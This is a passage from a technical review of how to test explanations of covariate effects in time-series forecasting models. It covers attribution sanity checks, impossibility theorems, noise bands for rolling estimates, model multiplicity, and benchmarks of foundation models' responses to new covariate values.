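Changing all three temperatures together may be enough for a planner. Raising them from 3 °C to 10 °C lowers the forecast by 2.8 without creating a jump, though this does not show which hour matters.

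### Randomising the model's weights

Another check replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo and co-authors proposed this check in 2018, along with a version that randomises the training labels.

*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) scores past time steps by how much a network's internal state changes as the input window moves forward. In a deletion test on MOMENT, a pretrained forecaster, the method passed at 99% of forecast steps on one dataset and 96% on another. However, its formula makes each lag's score a running total of terms that can't be negative. Because the total never falls from one lag to the next, the method ranks the lags in the same order for every series and every network, even one with random weights. The high pass rates therefore show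 that replacing a block of neighbouring values changes MOMENT's forecasts, but not that the method found which values mattered.

Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that gave every slope the wrong sign would also change when the weights change. Comparing paths over time can also mislead. In a linear model, temperature's contribution is β·(x − μ), so changing β only rescales or flips its path. Even with random weights, the path would have a correlation of 1 or −1 with the original. It is better to compare slopes, or the sizes of different inputs' contributions.

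### Is attention an explanation?

An attention weight shows how much of one time step a network mixes into its next calculation. Suppose the result is 0.9·v₁ + 0.1·v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the values from two past hours. If v₁ is 1 and v₂ is 50, the first hour adds 0.9 and the second adds 5, despite its smaller weight. If both values are 10, the result is 10 whichever hour gets the larger weight.

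In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in networks that process text often had little correlation with slope-based importance, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a trained network would not necessarily produce those alternative weights. When they trained complete networks to use different attention, the resulting weights were less useful to a simple second model. They argued that attention can offer one plausible explanation without being the only one.

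The evidence from forecasting mostly supports the critics. Li and colleagues' deletion test gave these pass rates for MOMENT:

| Explanation | Transformer readings | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 14% | 17% | 17% | 7% |
| Attention | 22% | 13% | 16% | 54% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 84% | 76% | 49% |
| TimeSHAP, a Shapley method | 99% | 68% | 44% | 65% |

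Attention was close to random on three datasets but clearly better on weather. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested TFT's weights against its own forecasts, with scores of −1.48 and −0.35 on two sets of transformer readings and 0.42 on weather. They used a simplified TFT without known-future covariates, so the full model might do better. Attention can therefore suggest which inputs to examine, but an analyst should change those inputs and check the effect on the forecasts before concluding that they matter.

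### What the impossibility results rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what contributions can show. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. First, the contributions add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function.

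Suppose two models forecast 40 units at a baseline of 18 °C and 44 at 5 °C. Around 5 °C, the first model's forecast falls by 0.4 units per degree of warming, while the second's rises by 0.4 units per degree until 7 °C and then falls. Temperature contributes +4 in both models, so an analyst who sees only the contribution cannot tell whether a slightly warmer day would raise or lower the forecast.

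The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the model can take many shapes away from the point of interest, as neural networks can, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood being studied. Under these assumptions, no rule based on the contribution can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule correctly classifies each rising model with probability p, it correctly classifies some falling models with probability at most 1 − p.

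This is a worst-case result, and explanations of real forecasters might be more reliable. But Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the simple family f = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, and found that under their conditions the contribution and the slope had opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the tests, while slopes did much better on some of the tabular data. None of the datasets was a time series.

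Because of the theorem, a forecaster cannot take a positive contribution as proof that raising the input would raise the forecast, or a zero contribution as proof that the input has no effect. The contributions can still correctly describe how the forecast differs from the baseline. If the local slope exists and is not zero, it still gives the right direction for a small enough change.

The theorem also applies only to a single contribution at a single point. One contribution does not show the direction of the curve, but in a model without interactions, plotting many contributions against temperature with a fixed baseline still shows the curve's shape.

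Running the model repeatedly avoids the problem. If an analyst knows that a forecast never changes by more than 1 unit per degree, 21 forecasts spaced half a degree apart cover a 10-degree range, and the forecast at any temperature in between is within 0.25 units of the nearest one. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten inputs that needs about 20,000 runs.

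*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are collinear. If two weather stations record nearly the same temperature, one network may rely on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. A faithful ranking has to change between the networks, so it is not stable. A ranking that treats the stations as tied can stay the same, but it is not complete because it doesn't order every pair.

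### How far do methods disagree?

Explanations of the same trained network can differ widely in quality, and the best method depends on the data. In the MOMENT tests, TimeSHAP did better than integrated gradients on transformer readings (99% against 84%) but worse on influenza (44% against 76%). Zheng and colleagues also applied several methods to a single IB-Forecast network for each dataset. On hourly transformer readings, replacing segments scored 0.82, integrated gradients 0.57, and Dynamask, which searches for a small set of sufficient inputs, 0.31. On weather, integrated gradients scored highest at 0.77, and replacing segments scored 0.70. These differences imply that the methods choose different inputs, but the scores don't measure how often two methods rank the same input first.

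Kechyn found that for a product almost always on promotion, adding up the SHAP credits could give the promotion marker a total near zero, wrongly suggesting that the model ignored it. Kechyn instead restores groups of inputs one after another, in a fixed order, and records how much the forecast actually changes at each step. A different order could give the promotion a different contribution.

Explanation methods can disagree even when every calculation is exact. In the demand example, the forecast is 44.8 on a working day at 30 °C and 40 on a weekend day at 18 °C. The table compares five ways of attributing the forecast to the inputs, all using the weekend day as the baseline.

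| Method | Temperature | Working day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each input alone to the baseline day | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Shapley values | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Remove each input alone from the actual day | 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Local slope times distance from the baseline | 7.2 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

The temperature effect ranges from 2.4 to 7.2 units for the same model, day and baseline, depending on the method. The last method gives the largest figure because it extends the slope at 30 °C down to 18 °C, although cooling stops at 22 °C. The two gradient methods also treat the day type as a continuous number, which a real calendar marker is not. Which figure an analyst needs depends on the question. The forecast would be 4.8 units lower if this working day were at 18 °C, while the same heat would add 2.4 units to the mild weekend day.

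## How can a real change in effect be told from noise?

Even a faithful explanation can suggest a change that never happened, because the forecaster comes from a limited sample and a partly random training process. Suppose the true relation is y = 0.5·x + noise, where x and the noise both have a variance of 1, and an analyst has 500 observations. The analyst estimates the slope in every window of 50 consecutive observations. Each estimate has a standard error of

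σ_noise / (σ_x·√n) = 1/√50 ≈ 0.14

so about 95% of the estimates fall between 0.22 and 0.78. The effect can appear to triple while the true slope stays at 0.5.

### Why noise looks like a trend

Each window shares 49 of its 50 observations with the next, so although the path has 451 points, the data contain only ten non-overlapping windows. Estimates from windows that start k steps apart have a correlation of about 1 − k/50, which reaches zero only when the windows no longer overlap. The estimate typically moves by 0.03 from one window to the next and by 0.14 over 25 steps. The noise therefore appears as slow rises and falls, which are easy to mistake for a gradual change in the effect.

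Climate researchers have argued for years over whether the correlation between El Niño and the Indian summer monsoon really changes over time. It seems to strengthen and weaken over decades, but sampling variation alone could produce similar swings.

The same can happen with a forecaster refitted every month on the latest five years of data. It can also happen with a foundation model whose history window moves forward one day at a time, because the model infers the covariate's effect from almost the same data each day.

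### Bands for a whole path

Analysts often draw a band of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a rolling estimate. This gives the right 95% range for one window chosen in advance. But readers scan the whole path for anything unusual, so they have many chances to mistake noise for a real change. With a separate 5% test for each hour of a year, about 438 hours would look significant even if nothing had changed.

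Cai and Juhl (2023), in *The distribution of rolling regression estimators*, calculate how wide the band must be to contain the whole path 95% of the time. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.499 if each window covers 10% of the sample, to 3.265 for windows of 20%, and to 2.825 for windows of 50%. In the example above, the corrected band extends about 0.5 on either side of each estimate. If a horizontal line fits inside the band from start to finish, the data are compatible with a constant slope.

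Cai and Juhl tested the bands on simulated series, with windows covering 20% of each sample. They also tested a smoothed method, which estimates the slope at each date by giving nearby observations more weight, then averages those slopes over each window. The table gives the share of 600-observation series in which the band contained the whole true path.

| True process | Usual band | Corrected band | Smoothed method |
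|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slope | 27% | 95% | 97% |
| Slope jumps from 1 to 1.5 halfway | 26% | 91% | 87% |
| Slope follows a random walk | 19% | 90% | 60% |
| Past value has no effect, but the level drifts upwards | 0% | 6% | 95% |

When the slope was constant, the usual band failed to contain the whole path in almost three-quarters of the series. The corrected band did much better, but with only 200 observations it contained the whole path in 84% of the series.

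In the last row, the regression leaves out an upward trend. The trend makes high values tend to follow high values, so yesterday's value appears to affect today's. For the trend and noise in this simulation, Cai and Juhl's formula implies that a regression on the whole sample would give yesterday's value a coefficient of about 0.84, although the true coefficient is zero. More data make the band narrower but don't move it towards the true value. The smoothed method avoids the error because it lets the level drift.

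The corrected band can also fail if the slope changes together with the variability of the input. A regression gives more weight to observations with extreme inputs. If temperature matters most in the months when it varies most, those months get the most weight and the estimate overstates the average effect.

### Estimating the effect at one date

A rolling window estimates an average over many dates. Kristensen and Lee (2019), in *Local Polynomial Estimation of Time-Varying Parameters in Nonlinear Models*, develop the theory for estimating a parameter θ at a single point u in the sample, where u runs from 0 to 1. They approximate θ near u by a polynomial, such as a straight line, and choose the one that maximises

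Σ K((t/n − u)/b)·ℓ_t

Here ℓ_t measures how well the model fits observation t, K gives less weight to distant observations, and the bandwidth b sets the width of the window. With 500 observations and b = 0.1, the estimate in the middle of the sample uses about 100 of them. Fitting a straight line rather than a constant gives better estimates at the ends of the sample, which matters to a forecaster who wants the latest effect.

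Kristensen and Lee prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, so an analyst can attach a standard error to it. The result requires that the parameter change smoothly and that, over short stretches, the series behave almost like a stationary one, whose statistical properties stay the same over time. The bandwidth must also shrink as the sample grows, but slowly enough that the number of nearby observations keeps growing.

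These conditions are reasonable for a slow change such as better insulation, but not for a lockdown that begins overnight. In Cai and Juhl's random-walk simulation, which breaks the smoothness assumption, the smoothed method's coverage fell from 85% to 60% as the sample grew from 200 to 600 observations. The normal approximation also applies to only one date at a time, so joining the separate intervals into a band would repeat the mistake of the usual rolling band.

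### Networks that agree on accuracy but not on effects

A trained network always gives the same slope for the same inputs. But training usually starts from random weights, and a different start can produce a network with a different slope and nearly the same accuracy.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares the variation from retraining a network with the variation from rerunning the explanation method. The study trained a recurrent network on data from four online courses, using five random starts for the network and five for the explanation method. Retraining the network changed the importance scores much more than rerunning the explanation did, and for one course it may also have changed how importance developed over time. Repeating the explanation of a single network would have missed most of this variation.

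Wildi and Hadji Misheva plot the average slope of their 100 Bitcoin networks at each date, with a band of two standard deviations across the networks. They also divide the average by the standard deviation to get a "synthetic t-statistic". They point out that this statistic reflects the randomness of the starting weights, not of the data, so it is not an ordinary significance test.

The size of the slope differed between networks, but it rose and fell at nearly the same times in all of them. On average, a single network's slope path correlated at about 0.99 with the mean path. For networks trained on S&P 500 returns, the figure was 0.96 to 0.98. Wildi and Hadji Misheva conjecture that the common movements come from the process that generates the data. They may, but all the networks had the same training data and received the same inputs at each date, so they could also have learned the same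 accidental pattern, or a similar curve whose slope changes with recent returns.

Because of this agreement, an analyst should calculate the change within each network first, then look at how much the changes differ between networks. Suppose three networks have temperature slopes of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3 in January, and −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2 in July. The ranges overlap, but the slope rises by 0.1 in every network.

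Barić and Horvatić use repeated training to decide which of the coefficients from their DCIts network to display. They train it five times on the same data and keep a coefficient only if its mean μ and standard deviation σ across the runs satisfy

|μ| > 1.95·σ

They describe this as a conservative filter for plots, not a formal test. It is strict for a single coefficient, which would pass only about 1.2% of the time if its five values were normal draws around zero. But five series and ten lags give 250 coefficients, so about three would pass by chance.

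A coefficient can also be wrong in the same way in every run. For a series that did not depend on its past, DCIts produced a false coefficient of 0.49 even after averaging over five runs. If an effect changes sign, the analyst would also have to apply the filter separately at each date or in each regime, because the effect's mean over the whole test period could be close to zero.

### The range across equally good models

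Random starts are only one source of alternatives. An analyst could also have chosen a forest, a different network size or a longer history. The collection of models that are almost as accurate as the best one is called a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) applies the idea to forecasting and includes every trained model that satisfies

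validation error ≤ 1.05 × lowest validation error

Suppose four demand models have errors of 2.00%, 2.04%, 2.09% and 2.30%, and the analyst excludes any model with an error above 2.10%, which leaves the first three. If the temperature slope changes between two winters by +0.10, +0.02 and −0.05 in those models, the analyst should report a range of −0.05 to +0.10, because the models disagree even on the direction of the change.

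Fisher and co-authors introduced this kind of reporting for importance scores, as *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) explains. They compute an input's importance in every model in the set and report the lowest and highest values. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) does something similar with partial-dependence curves and also reports the share of trained models that belong to the set. A high share can mean that many different models work well, or that the analyst trained many near-copies of one model.

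The range depends on the 5% tolerance and on which models the analyst tried, so it is not a confidence interval. Adding another good model can widen the range, but if that model has the lowest error so far, it also lowers the error limit, which can exclude other models and narrow the range. The data also determine which models qualify. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) finds that existing importance measures for such sets of models are unstable when the data change slightly, so the analyst needs to vary the sample as well as the model.

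*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) fits random forests to resampled versions of a dataset of over 34,000 questionnaire scores, keeps the accurate ones and compares their partial-dependence curves. In the study, a relation that appears in all of these forests counts as strong evidence of a robust trend. That claim is too strong if the forests all use the same inputs, because they could all be missing the same variable.

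### Resampling the data in blocks

A bootstrap estimates sampling noise by drawing many new datasets from the original one with replacement, refitting the forecaster to each, and recomputing the effect path. A block bootstrap draws whole stretches of time, because drawing single hours would treat neighbouring hours as independent and usually make the uncertainty bands too narrow. If the forecaster uses lagged inputs, each observation should keep its original lagged values, so that no input window jumps from March to October.

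Goulet Coulombe uses this approach for the coefficients of the macroeconomic forest. Each tree is trained on a random selection of two-year blocks, and the trees' coefficients are treated as draws from a distribution of plausible values. Their spread gives 68% and 90% credible regions, which contain the coefficient with those probabilities under the method's assumptions. The regions are wider in periods when the data are noisier.

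The method assumes that the series is stationary and that the blocks are long enough to be treated as independent. Data from 1961 to 2014 contain only about 27 two-year blocks, and few of them include a recession. A region for an indicator's effect in recessions therefore depends on a handful of episodes. Stationarity is also a strong assumption for an analyst looking for a permanent change.

Goulet Coulombe tested whether the forest estimates changes that are not there by simulating six kinds of process, with about 100 candidate variables that could drive the coefficients. In one process, the coefficients were constant and only the noise level varied, and the forest's forecasts were only slightly worse than those of an ordinary regression. Plots of single simulated series also suggest that the forest rarely estimates false changes. Counting how often the regions contain the coefficients'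 true path would be stronger evidence.

### Testing contributions against outcomes

So far, the bands describe how much an estimated effect could vary. A Shapley regression tests whether the effect helps to explain what happened. Let φ_k(t) be the contribution of input k to a forecast for a period outside the training data. The analyst regresses the actual outcomes on these contributions:

y(t) = c + Σ γ_k·φ_k(t) + e(t)

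If the model has learned the relation correctly, every γ_k should be close to 1. If γ_k is close to zero, the input changes the forecast, but those changes have little relation to the outcome. Buckmann, Joseph and Robertson use this regression to test the inputs of machine-learning models that forecast US unemployment.

An analyst can adapt the test to look for a change by keeping the forecaster and baseline fixed and estimating γ separately for two periods. Suppose cold weather contributes 4 units to a demand forecast in both winters. If γ for temperature is 1 in the first winter and 0.5 in the second, the same cold goes with 4 extra units of demand in the first winter and 2 in the second. If the forecaster has correctly learned a nonlinear effect, the nonlinearity does not create a false change, because the contributions already include it.

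The standard errors have to account for regression errors that are correlated from hour to hour. If the temperature and daylight contributions rise and fall together, the regression may not be able to estimate their coefficients separately. A γ of 1 in both winters supports the model's total temperature contribution, but doesn't show that the model divides it correctly among individual hours.

### Simulating a constant effect

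Few forecasting pipelines meet the assumptions behind published confidence bands, because a pipeline may combine rescaled windows, several random starts, a tuning step and an approximate explanation method. The analyst can measure the whole pipeline's noise by running it on data in which the effect is constant.

Brain researchers use a similar check when estimating how the connection between two regions changes over time. *Assessment of dynamic functional connectivity in resting‐state fMRI* explains that moving windows can produce spurious fluctuations because each window contains limited data. Researchers therefore construct surrogate data that keep properties such as each signal's correlation with its own past, but in which the connection between the regions is constant.

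For a forecaster with covariates, the steps are:

1. Choose one measure of change before looking at the results, such as the difference in average slope between two winters.
2. Fit a model to the real data in which the covariate's effect follows a fixed curve. A straight line would be too restrictive, because the test could then mistake curvature for a change over time.
3. Simulate new target series from this model, using the real covariate values and drawing the residuals in blocks.
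4. Run the full pipeline on every simulated series, with the same windows, tuning, random starts and explanation method.
5. Compare the change in the real data with the changes in the simulations.

Suppose the slope changes by 0.1 in the real data, and by at least as much in 29 of 199 simulations with a constant effect. The p-value is (29 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.15, so a change of this size is not unusual when the effect is constant. With ten random starts per series, the simulations require 1,990 training runs. A foundation model needs no retraining, so testing one requires only additional forecasts and explanations.

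A p-value of 0.15 does not show that the effect stayed the same. The analyst can repeat the simulations with a real change built in to see how often the test detects it. In the example at the start of this section, the difference between two separate windows of 50 observations has a standard error of 0.2. If the true slope rose from 0.5 to 0.7, a 5% test would detect the change only about 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 400 observations in each window.

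## Does a forecaster respond correctly to new covariate values?

An effect can pass every test for noise and still be wrong. For example, a forecaster might respond to temperature the same way after each retraining, but only half as strongly as it should. Checking this requires knowing the true response, so researchers run a simulated system twice from the same starting point with different future inputs. They then compare the true difference between the outcomes with the difference between the corresponding forecasts.

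### Size and timing

Won summarises this comparison in two numbers. Let Δy be the true change in the outcome at each step of the horizon, and Δŷ the change in the forecast. Then

what-if error = ‖Δŷ − Δy‖ / ‖Δy‖

sensitivity ratio = ‖Δŷ‖ / ‖Δy‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over the horizon. In the first section's ARX model, one extra degree at a single step changes demand by −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1 over three steps. The table scores five possible predictions of that response.

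| Predicted response | What-if error | Sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 (correct) | 0 | 1 |
| −0.2, −0.1, −0.05 (half strength) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.4, 0, 0 (first step only) | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 0, −0.4, −0.2 (one step late) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0, 0, 0 (no response) | 1.00 | 0 |

The model that responds late gets the size of the response almost exactly right, but its what-if error is as large as that of a model that ignores the covariate.

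### Forecasts for simulated machines

Won simulated six kinds of machine, mostly oscillators, in which a push keeps affecting the motion for many steps. Each forecaster received 1,024 past values of the input and output. It then forecast the next 128 outputs for the original future input and for six alternatives, such as doubling the input or removing it. For comparison, Won fitted classical models such as ARX to the same histories. The table gives the median what-if error over 30 machines of each kind.

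| Machine | TimesFM-2.5 | TabPFN-TS | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2, retrained | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response after a delay | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Simple oscillator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Oscillator with two frequencies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Oscillator with a stiffening spring | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Resonance followed by saturation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
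| Oscillator with friction | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The last column favours the classical side, because it shows whichever of six methods did best on the test machines.

TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS barely responded to the changed inputs, with sensitivity ratios below 0.15 on every kind of machine. By default, both models relate the output at each time step to the inputs at that same step. But a push has almost no effect on a lightly damped oscillator at the step when it is applied. Its effect peaks about a quarter of a cycle later, which is 4 to 12 steps for the simple oscillators in this test.

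Won then gave TimesFM-2.5 another 32 covariates, each a copy of the input shifted by a different lag. Its sensitivity ratio rose to between 0.81 and 1.08, so the default way of supplying covariates had caused the missing response. The what-if error was still between 0.40 and 0.87, because a regression on so many similar columns estimates the shape of the response poorly.

Chronos-2 responded to earlier inputs in the right direction, but its response was only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size. More history helped only up to a point. For the simple oscillator, its error was still 0.57 with 8,192 past values, while ARX reached 0.02 with 256. Multiplying the predicted response by the best constant would have lowered the error only to 0.56, because the response also had the wrong shape.

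Chronos-2 also compresses large input values before using them, which may be why doubling the input usually produced the weakest relative response. Undoing the compression raised the sensitivity ratio on five of the six kinds of machine but reduced the error on only two.

Chronos-2 did better when the recorded output was noisier, whereas ARX did worse. Won therefore added random noise to the past outputs and averaged four forecasts. This reduced the error on all six kinds of machine, including from 0.67 to 0.36 for the simple oscillator. The clean simulated histories may have been unlike the series in Chronos-2's pretraining data, but Won's tests do not show why the noise helped.

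### A 26-minute repair

Won also retrained Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on 3,000 simulated series from five of the six kinds of machine. The sensitivity ratio rose to between 0.83 and 0.96, and the what-if error fell by 50% to 75%. The error also halved on the oscillator with friction, which Won had left out of the training data. A specialised network trained on the same series did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from the training data, not from Chronos-2's general forecasting ability.

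Classical identification remained far better on the simple oscillator, for which ARX has exactly the right form. On the nonlinear machines, the retrained model beat the best classical method in five of eight comparisons, tied in two and lost one. Two of the four kinds of nonlinear machine came from the simulators that had produced the retrained model's training data. A classical method that was given the true equations and had to estimate only their constants made almost no error on the three kinds where Won tried it.

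The retrained model did less well on recordings of real equipment. Its ordinary forecast error on the Silverbox benchmark rose from 0.544 to 0.629 after retraining, while ARX's was 0.077. Silverbox oscillates about once every nine samples, faster than the machines in the training data. When Won resampled the recording so that each cycle covered three times as many samples, the error fell to 0.268. A company that retrains a forecaster on simulated equipment should therefore check that the simulations cover its own equipment's time scale.

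The retraining also worsened the model's forecasts of series without covariates. On 200 hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition, its median scaled error rose from 0.69 to 0.89. Mixing ordinary series into the training data did not prevent this. Won therefore recommends using the retrained model only for what-if questions.

### The shuffle test for real data

Recordings of real systems have no known what-if response, but an analyst can still test whether a forecaster uses a covariate:

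1. Forecast many past periods with the true future covariate values, and measure the error.
2. Replace those future values with the ones from another period, leave the history unchanged, and forecast again.
3. Subtract the first error from the second.

The result is the shuffle gain, which is zero for a model that ignores the covariate. On three public recordings of real equipment, Won found gains of −0.01 to +0.01 for TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, +0.23 to +0.68 for Chronos-2, and +1.06 to +1.23 for ARX.

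The gain can be positive even when the model's response is the wrong size. Suppose the true effect of x is b, the model's is b̂, and the swapped values are independent of the true ones. If nothing else differs, swapping raises the mean squared error by 2·b·b̂·Var(x). With b = −0.4 and a variance of 1, the increase is 0.32 for a correct model and 0.16 for one that responds at half strength. A response with the wrong sign would make the gain negative.

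The test results also depend on the choice of data. Swapping the temperatures of two similar January nights barely changes the forecast, even if the model uses temperature correctly. Won excluded one recording because it repeated every 624 samples, so a model could forecast it perfectly by copying earlier values and ignoring the input.

### Values outside the history

Suppose the summer working days in the history reach at most 26 °C, and tomorrow will be 35 °C. In the demand example, the correct forecast is 47.8 units. A model that extends the cooling line gets this right, while a forest stays near 42.4, the demand at 26 °C. If the history reaches only 20 °C, it contains no cooling, so you can't tell from the history alone what happens at 35 °C.

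TabPFN-TS has a limit similar to the forest's. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which introduced it, tested it on ten kinds of simulated series. Covariates improved the forecasts for most kinds but helped little for a steadily growing series, because the model does not extend linear growth beyond the target values in its history.

Ashok and colleagues tested new covariate values on a larger scale. Their benchmark, WhatIf-Bench, has 37,665 tasks built from simulations of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. They added covariate effects of known size to the simulated series. Each history contains between 1 and 64 events in which one or more covariates change temporarily, and the model must forecast the target during one further event. In "Replay" tasks, the covariates repeat values from a past event. In "Novel" tasks, they go beyond every value in the history.

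The skill score compares each model's error with that of a baseline forecast that repeats the last observed value. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one with the same error as the baseline scores 0%.

| Model | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, a language model | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL, a forecasting foundation model | 80.4% | 23.6% |
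| XGBoost, boosted decision trees | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Every model had lower skill on Novel tasks (−7% to 50%) than on Replay tasks (48% to 85%). The language models received the data as text with the variable names removed, so they could not use outside knowledge of power grids or traffic. They took minutes per forecast, while most of the forecasting models took less than half a second.

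On Novel tasks, both language models scored 75% when one covariate changed, but 19% and 15% when five changed together. Chronos-2's skill on Novel tasks rose from 6% with the fewest past events to 35% with the most.

Some of the Novel tasks may be impossible to solve from the history. When five covariates change together in a single past event, the history doesn't show how much each one contributed. The new values can also be extreme. A covariate that peaked at 8 times its normal value in the history may reach 13 to 20 times its normal value in the test. One of the traffic effects grows exponentially, so going from 8 to 13 times the normal value makes it about 245 times as large. The scores therefore probably understate how well these models would handle a day two degrees hotter than any in the history.

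In other respects the benchmark is easier than real forecasting. Every covariate affects the target, and does so at the same time step, so a model does not have to find a delay.

Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, tested six foundation models on 88,476 series from simulated cancer treatment, German rivers and hospital records, some with simulated outcomes. They distinguish three kinds of novelty:

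- **Out-of-support:** a numerical value leaves its historical range. After doses of 1 and 3, a dose of 2 is familiar and a dose of 4 is new.
- **Policy switch:** a patient who has had one treatment gets a different one.
- **Policy onset:** a patient who has had no treatment starts one.

Errors were higher with new covariate values than with familiar ones in 52 of 54 comparisons. The two exceptions, one for TimesFM-2.5 and one for an older model, Moirai-1.1, were almost ties. The comparisons share models and datasets, and the researchers report no error bars, but the pattern is too consistent to be a quirk of one dataset.

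Higher errors on new values do not necessarily mean that the models responded to them less accurately. If a model always responds at half strength, its error is 1 when the true change is 2 units and 5 when the true change is 10. The river results are compatible with this explanation. Chronos-2's scaled error rose from 1.06 for familiar upstream flows to 1.90 for moderately new flows and 5.41 for extreme ones. But it predicted the direction of the next change correctly slightly more often for moderately new flows (57%) and extreme flows (60%) than for familiar ones (53%).

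Errors increased most when a simulated cancer patient started a first treatment, reaching roughly 24 to 57 times those for familiar treatments. An untreated patient's history contains nothing about how the tumour responds to radiotherapy, so a better forecaster would need information from other patients or a description of the treatment. Pan and colleagues suggest researching both.

New covariate values are often rare in real data, so average accuracy can hide a poor response to them. In one dataset in *SLiDE* (2026), only 60 of 1,579 test samples had values outside the training range. In a test on electricity prices, the paper's model, which uses structured linear dynamics, had a much larger advantage over other forecasters on such samples than on samples within the range.

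### Why other studies find sensible responses

These failures seem to conflict with the German load study, where Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS responded sensibly to weather and holidays and were more accurate with the covariates. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) also reports that covariates helped its model most where they plausibly drive the target.

This is partly because accuracy is a poor measure of the size of a response. A model that uses half the true slope b leaves a squared error of (b − b/2)²·Var(x), a quarter of the error from ignoring the covariate. It therefore gets 75% of the possible improvement in accuracy while giving a planner half the true effect. In Won's simulations, the accuracy of forecasts and the accuracy of what-if responses had a rank correlation of 0.92, because the input drove most of the motion. Electricity load depends much more on its own past, so forecast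 accuracy is weaker evidence that a load model responds correctly.

The load study also relied mainly on weather and calendar values for the same hour as the forecast. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026) tested such same-step relations directly in *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*. In one experiment, they calculated the target from three known covariates, using a square root and a square. With a week of hourly history, adding the covariates reduced TabPFN-TS's scaled squared error from 0.361 to 0.001. In another experiment, Chronos-2 overtook TabPFN-TS as the researchers made the target depend more on its own previous value.

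The difference between same-step and delayed effects explains how TabPFN-TS can do well on load but fail on Won's machines. It explains less about Chronos-2, whose error in the three-covariate experiment rose from 0.186 without the covariates to 0.200 with them.

*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) provides a case between the two extremes. In its simulated system, each unit of the covariate immediately adds 1 to the target, and half of the target's value carries over to the next step. When the covariate varied at random in the history, which ruled out confounding, the models estimated the immediate effect as 0.84 (Chronos-2), 0.88 (TabPFN-TS), 0.95 (TiRex-2) and 1.32 (TimesFM-2.5).

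The last figure is almost exactly the slope of a same-step regression. Half of the covariate's value also carries over to the next step, so a high value today usually follows a high value yesterday, whose effect has not yet faded. The regression slope includes both effects, which makes it 1/(1 − 0.5·0.5) = 1.33. A lasting one-unit increase in the covariate would add 1 at first, then 1.5, and eventually 2. A model that predicts 1.33 at every step therefore overestimates the first effect and underestimates the later ones.

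Delayed effects are also a problem outside simulations. Bai found that pretrained models responded two to five times too weakly on two physical systems whose controls had been set at random. *Foundations without Fundamentals* tested forecasts of the Delaware River using measurements from a station 100 miles upstream, with a lag of about 14 hours. Adding the station reduced the error of the linear forecaster, DLinear, by 24.2%, but reduced Chronos-2's error by only 5.9%. Both models ended with nearly the same error, 6.69 and 6.74, because Chronos-2 had been more accurate without the covariate. Ranking the models by accuracy would therefore not have shown the difference in how they used the upstream measurements.

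A weak response can be correct when a covariate is measured with error. If recorded temperatures have a variance of 16, of which independent errors contribute 4, the best linear forecast uses (16 − 4)/16 = 75% of the true slope. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) found that, after fine-tuning, Chronos-2 was the most accurate model when future covariates were exact or slightly noisy, but a network called TimesNet overtook it as the noise increased. Measurement error can't justify the weak responses in Won's simulations, though, because the models received the exact inputs.

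For a grid operator, the load study is good evidence that the models use tomorrow's temperature sensibly on an ordinary cold day. Separate tests would be needed for a record heatwave, with temperatures outside the range in the models' history, and for a building that takes hours to warm up, which would delay the effect of temperature on load.

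## Does a what-if forecast show what an intervention would do?

A planner who compares forecasts for two prices usually wants to know what would happen if the shop changed its price. A forecasting model trained on past records instead estimates the sales to expect in a week when we see that price.

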